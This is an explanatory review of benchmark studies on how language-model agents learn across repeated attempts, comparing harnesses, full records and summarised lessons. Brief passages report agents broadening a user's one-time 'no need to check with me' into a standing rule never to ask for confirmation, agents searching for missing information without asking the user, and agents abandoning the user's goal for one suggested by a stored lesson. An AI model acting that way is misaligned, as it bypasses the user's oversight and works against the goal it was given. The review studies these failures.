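An agent gets three trials at each game and starts each trial with no memory of the earlier ones. A trial consists of 5 plays, or 10 for the five hardest games. Li and colleagues rescale the scores so that 100 is the best known result, and give each of the hardest games three times the weight of the others. They report four measures, shown here for an invented agent that scores 20, 40, 30, 60 and 50.

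| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | Highest score in the trial | 60 |
| Mean | Average of all scores | 40 |
| Learning gain | Average of the last two scores minus average of the first two (three in a ten-attempt game) | 55 − 30 = 25 |
| Learning slope | Slope of the straight line that best fits the scores | 8 points per attempt |

The peak is the weakest evidence of learning, because an agent that plays erratically will sometimes have a good game. Claude Opus 5 still reached a peak of 53.4 when it played with no memory of earlier attempts, although its mean was 36.6 and its learning gain was −5.1. The two other models that Li and colleagues tested without memory had learning gains close to zero. Later attempts are therefore not easier than earlier ones, so a clearly positive gain is good evidence that an agent used its experience.

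The next table shows some of the results. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are programming harnesses that let a model run code and work with files.

| Player | Peak | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | 5.2 |
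| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | 6.3 |
| Average of all people | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | 1.8 |

Li and colleagues tested whether agents had learned the rule or just the setting by also having them play the same games without reshuffling. Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points per attempt when the setting stayed the same and by 3.5 when it changed. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement dropped from 4.9 points per attempt to 2.2, so a large part of what it learned applied only to the setting it had seen.

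In one round of SynergyCorp, Opus 5 had worked out how the objects on a boss's desk relate to what that boss rewards, so it often chose an effective action for a new boss immediately and scored 137. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67. GPT-5 Mini learned even less in a game about choosing dishes for a king. It kept serving the first dish on the menu, even though the menu changed and the king had rejected dishes in that position before.

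A model could know a rule and still use it poorly. In Haunted Inn, Opus 5 correctly noted which guests must not have neighbouring rooms, but it assigned rooms one at a time and had no safe room left for the last guest. In the next game, it kept rooms free for the guests who were hardest to place.

### How far ahead are people?

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, without AI tools or code. They were paid to take part, and the top scorers got a bonus. The highest human row in the table combines the results of whoever had the highest peak score in each game, selected afterwards, so it may include up to 20 different people. An agent's peak score is the average over its three trials.

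This comparison favours people. Claude Opus 5.5's peak varied by roughly 10 points between trials of a typical game, so taking its best result from 25 trials of each game would probably raise its peak above 84.3. The average participant scored far below most of the agents. The study therefore shows that some people can find better strategies than the agents usually do, but not that people in general learn these games better.

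Li and colleagues suggest that the best human players explore more, whereas agents tend to repeat what has worked, much like greedy players in bandit games. In the fixed games, the average similarity between actions in consecutive attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 for the top three people in each game and 0.66 for agents built on Opus 5. After a drop in score, these people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases, and the agents did so in 52 of 238.

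The figures on personal bests are weak evidence, because the researchers selected the human players for their high peaks, and such players will have set more personal bests. Some of the agents also kept nothing between attempts, which makes it harder for them to recover or to vary their attempts deliberately.

People did worse in games that required long sequences of actions or exact calculation. In Model Auditor, the player tests an unfamiliar machine and then predicts its outputs. Opus 5 wrote programs to search for the machine's rules and reached a score of 100. The two people with the highest peak scores ran dozens of tests in the first two attempts but almost none in the last two. They may have been tired, or confident that they already understood the machine.

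### The effect of the harness

Li and colleagues also ran the same models in different harnesses. The harness in the last row prompts the model for one action at a time and keeps nothing from one attempt to the next.

| Model | Harness | Peak | Mean | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| | Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
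| | Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| | Simple loop without memory | 48.7 | 30.5 | −0.1 |

Switching GPT-5.6 Sol to Codex, its developer's own harness, raised its results to the level of Opus 5 in OpenCode. Ranking models in a single harness therefore partly measures how well each model suits that harness. Li and colleagues attribute this fit to developers training models on their own harnesses and adapting the harnesses to the models, but they didn't test this. Better results didn't always cost more, as Opus 5 cost about $0.65 per attempt in Claude Code and $2.57 in OpenCode.

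Li and colleagues also report that Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, do better in OpenCode than with any of the special methods for storing experience. They credit OpenCode's flexibility, which lets the model reread earlier feedback, run a calculation or check a plan before it acts. But GPT-5 Mini had a lower peak and mean in OpenCode than with any of those methods or with no memory at all. A weaker model may need a harness that makes more of the decisions for it.

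*SCLATE* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested ten models on 30 simulated workdays with several combinations of harness and memory system. Every memory system did better than the same harness without memory, but none was the best for every model.

### Do full records beat summaries?

Li and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn better from complete records of earlier games than from summaries. They compared six methods within the simple loop. The full-records method adds all earlier games to the context and drops the oldest when space runs out. ReasoningBank extracts a few general lessons from each game, whether the agent did well or badly. EvoTest rewrites both the agent's instructions and a small program that tracks the state of the game. The table gives the peak and then the mean.

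| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 63.3 / 48.0 | 60.9 / 48.2 | 48.7 / 37.3 |
| Reflections (Reflexion) | 61.6 / 40.4 | 64.8 / 48.8 | 53.5 / 34.4 |
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 59.9 / 40.1 | 60.2 / 45.3 | 51.9 / 32.5 |
| Rewritten instructions (EvoTest) | 62.4 / 48.0 | 66.1 / 51.3 | 47.5 / 31.8 |
| Workflows from successes | 56.1 / 37.0 | 50.7 / 37.8 | 47.0 / 28.9 |
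| Nothing | 54.7 / 31.9 | 53.4 / 36.6 | 48.7 / 30.5 |

With Kimi K3, full records led on all four measures, though EvoTest had the same mean to one decimal place. With Opus 5, both EvoTest and Reflexion had higher peaks and means than full records. Averaged over the three models, full records had the best mean and learning gain, and Reflexion had the best peak. Most differences between the leading methods are no larger than the variation between trials. The results show that full records are a strong default, but not that they are generally better than a good summary.

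Workflows did worst, probably because they came only from successful games. In an unfamiliar game, an agent has few successes, and much of what it can learn comes from its failures.

In fixed games, full records averaged 5 to 7 points higher than Reflexion with all three models. In reshuffled games, Reflexion was 7 points ahead with Opus 5 and 2 points ahead with GPT-5 Mini, but 10 points behind with Kimi K3. If the model finds the right rule and states it clearly, general lessons probably carry over to a new setting better than exact details, as they did in Dagan and colleagues' Minecraft tests.

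A test of retrieval alone supports this explanation. In *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, Krishnan (2025) examined whether software could find a relevant past task when the objects had changed, such as matching "clean a salt shaker" to "clean an apple". Searching by recorded actions worked well with familiar objects but much worse with new ones. Summaries that omitted object names carried over more reliably.

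*Continual Learning Bench* makes a stronger case for plain records. In one of its six tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names and gets a better score if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong. The benchmark measures how much of the possible improvement an agent achieves:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{score with memory} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

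An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a normalised gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history in its context, averaged a gain of 25.4% over the six tasks. The table compares different kinds of memory for GPT-5.4.

| Memory | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0 (extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
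| Codex (condenses long histories) | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE (playbook) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The researchers conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, which is true of the total score, but Mem0 matched plain context on gain. Sonnet 4.6 also gained less with a notepad (18.2%), and its total score fell by more than the lower gain would explain. It seems to have done worse with the notepad even before it had anything to remember, so keeping notes may have interfered with the task.

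Sonnet's notepad, however, was the best at preserving useful knowledge when conditions changed, while plain context helped models adapt quickly to the new ones. The sequences were also only tens of problems long, and a full record of a year's work would not fit in the context. Full records were expensive even in Learn2Play Bench. With Opus 5, they cost about $3.09 per attempt, compared with $0.79 for Reflexion, and the means were nearly the same.

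### When a wrong rule blocks discovery

A player who writes down "Lever B does not start the pump" may never pull that lever again, like a greedy player who abandons the best option in a bandit game. Something similar happened in GemForge, a game about combining ingredients into more valuable gems. In one trial, Opus 5 with EvoTest combined jade with opal once and got worthless slag. The rewritten instructions later ruled out all combinations of higher-level gems, including ones the agent had never tried. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791.

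Li and colleagues caution that this case doesn't prove that summarising causes the overall difference between the methods, and their other results give more reason for caution. In the same game, EvoTest with Kimi K3 had an average peak of 81.8 on the rescaled measure, compared with 28.6 for full records. A full record also allows a model to reconsider a rule but doesn't ensure that it will. Opus 5 in OpenCode could still look back at its earlier games, but it also decided after one failure never to combine third-level gems, and it kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

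*Is this machine playing?* (2026) provides better evidence that such notes cause harm. Its agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world and kept notes in a memory file. One agent, among the weakest tower builders in its group, had noted that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted every mention of this false belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. This was a single agent, chosen because it had done badly, but the researchers changed only its notes.

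An agent can make a rule too broad when it writes the rule down or when it later reads it. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent records a user's "go ahead, no need to check with me" as a general instruction not to ask for confirmation. Agents also sometimes infer a broader rule from a note that kept the original limits, so accurate notes do not fully solve the problem.

In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), an agent wrote a free-form lesson after each task. Many lessons improved results on similar tasks but worsened them on tasks just outside the range where the lesson applied, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Errors accumulated as the agent added lessons, especially when the researchers chose which lessons to keep based only on whether they helped with the task that had inspired them.

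Lessons from one kind of work can also displace those from another. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) describes agents that, after a series of database tasks, rewrote their own instructions to require exploratory lookups. When the user left out necessary information in later tasks, the agents searched for it instead of asking.

One remedy is to store the strength of the evidence along with the rule. Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents through Bayesian Selection*, keep two counts for each stored procedure, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures, and estimate its chance of success as

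$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

If both counts start at 1, one failure lowers the estimate for "open the valve, pull lever B" from 50% to 33%, and ten failures lower it to 8%. The formula that chooses a procedure also adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB1 does. Once a procedure has both succeeded and failed, a language model compares the successes with the failures and adds any missing condition, such as waiting for the gauge.

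The system solved 90.3% of new household tasks in ALFWorld. But it built its memory from 2,851 recorded attempts at similar tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do after a single failure in an unfamiliar game. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tests a stricter variant, in which a rule takes effect only after several attempts have supported it.

### Ignored, badly written or redundant?

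Even a correct summary helps only if the model uses it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered what agents had stored to test whether the agents used it. They emptied or shuffled the records of past attempts, or swapped them for records of unrelated tasks. They also garbled the condensed lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols.

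Damaging the records clearly lowered performance on most tasks, while damaging the lessons usually made little difference. This pattern held across several ways of storing experience and across small and large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

One possible reason is that the agents could get the same information from the records. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. On four kinds of website task, removing the lessons lowered the success rate, but garbling them or replacing them with symbols had almost no effect and sometimes helped slightly. So the lessons' content can't explain most of their benefit. A block of text in the expected place may have changed how the model approached the task. Similarly, in Min and colleagues' experiments, worked examples still helped when their labels were random.

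Lessons can also be redundant because the model already knows enough. On two sets of 100 questions that require combining several facts, damaging either the records or the lessons changed accuracy by no more than a few points, which is probably noise with so few questions.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest that models partly ignore lessons. They estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced Qwen3 32B's output, and found that the lessons consistently had little influence and the current attempt had the most. But models don't ignore lessons entirely. In some website tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them, the agent had abandoned the user's goal for one suggested by a lesson, or followed advice that didn't fit the page.

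Learn2Play Bench gives stronger evidence that models can use summaries. With Reflexion, an agent keeps only its written lessons between attempts, and common sense is a poor guide to the games' hidden rules. Reflexion still raised Opus 5's mean score from 36.6 to 48.8 and its learning gain from −5.1 to +11.6. Meaningless text is very unlikely to have produced these improvements, although Li and colleagues didn't test this. Garbling the lessons in these games, as Zhao and colleagues did in website tasks, would show how much of the improvement depends on their content.

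The most likely explanation for the website results is therefore that many of the lessons contained little the model needed. Zhao and colleagues found that many were vague or generic. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models, and its results also suggest that concrete advice works better than general advice. Across four sets of tasks, Qwen3 8B averaged 30.6 without memory, 31.8 with general insights and 37.9 with step-by-step workflows. In BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions, its score fell from 11.7 without memory to 7.8 with insights and 10.4 with workflows, so even concrete advice can be worse than none when it doesn't suit the task.
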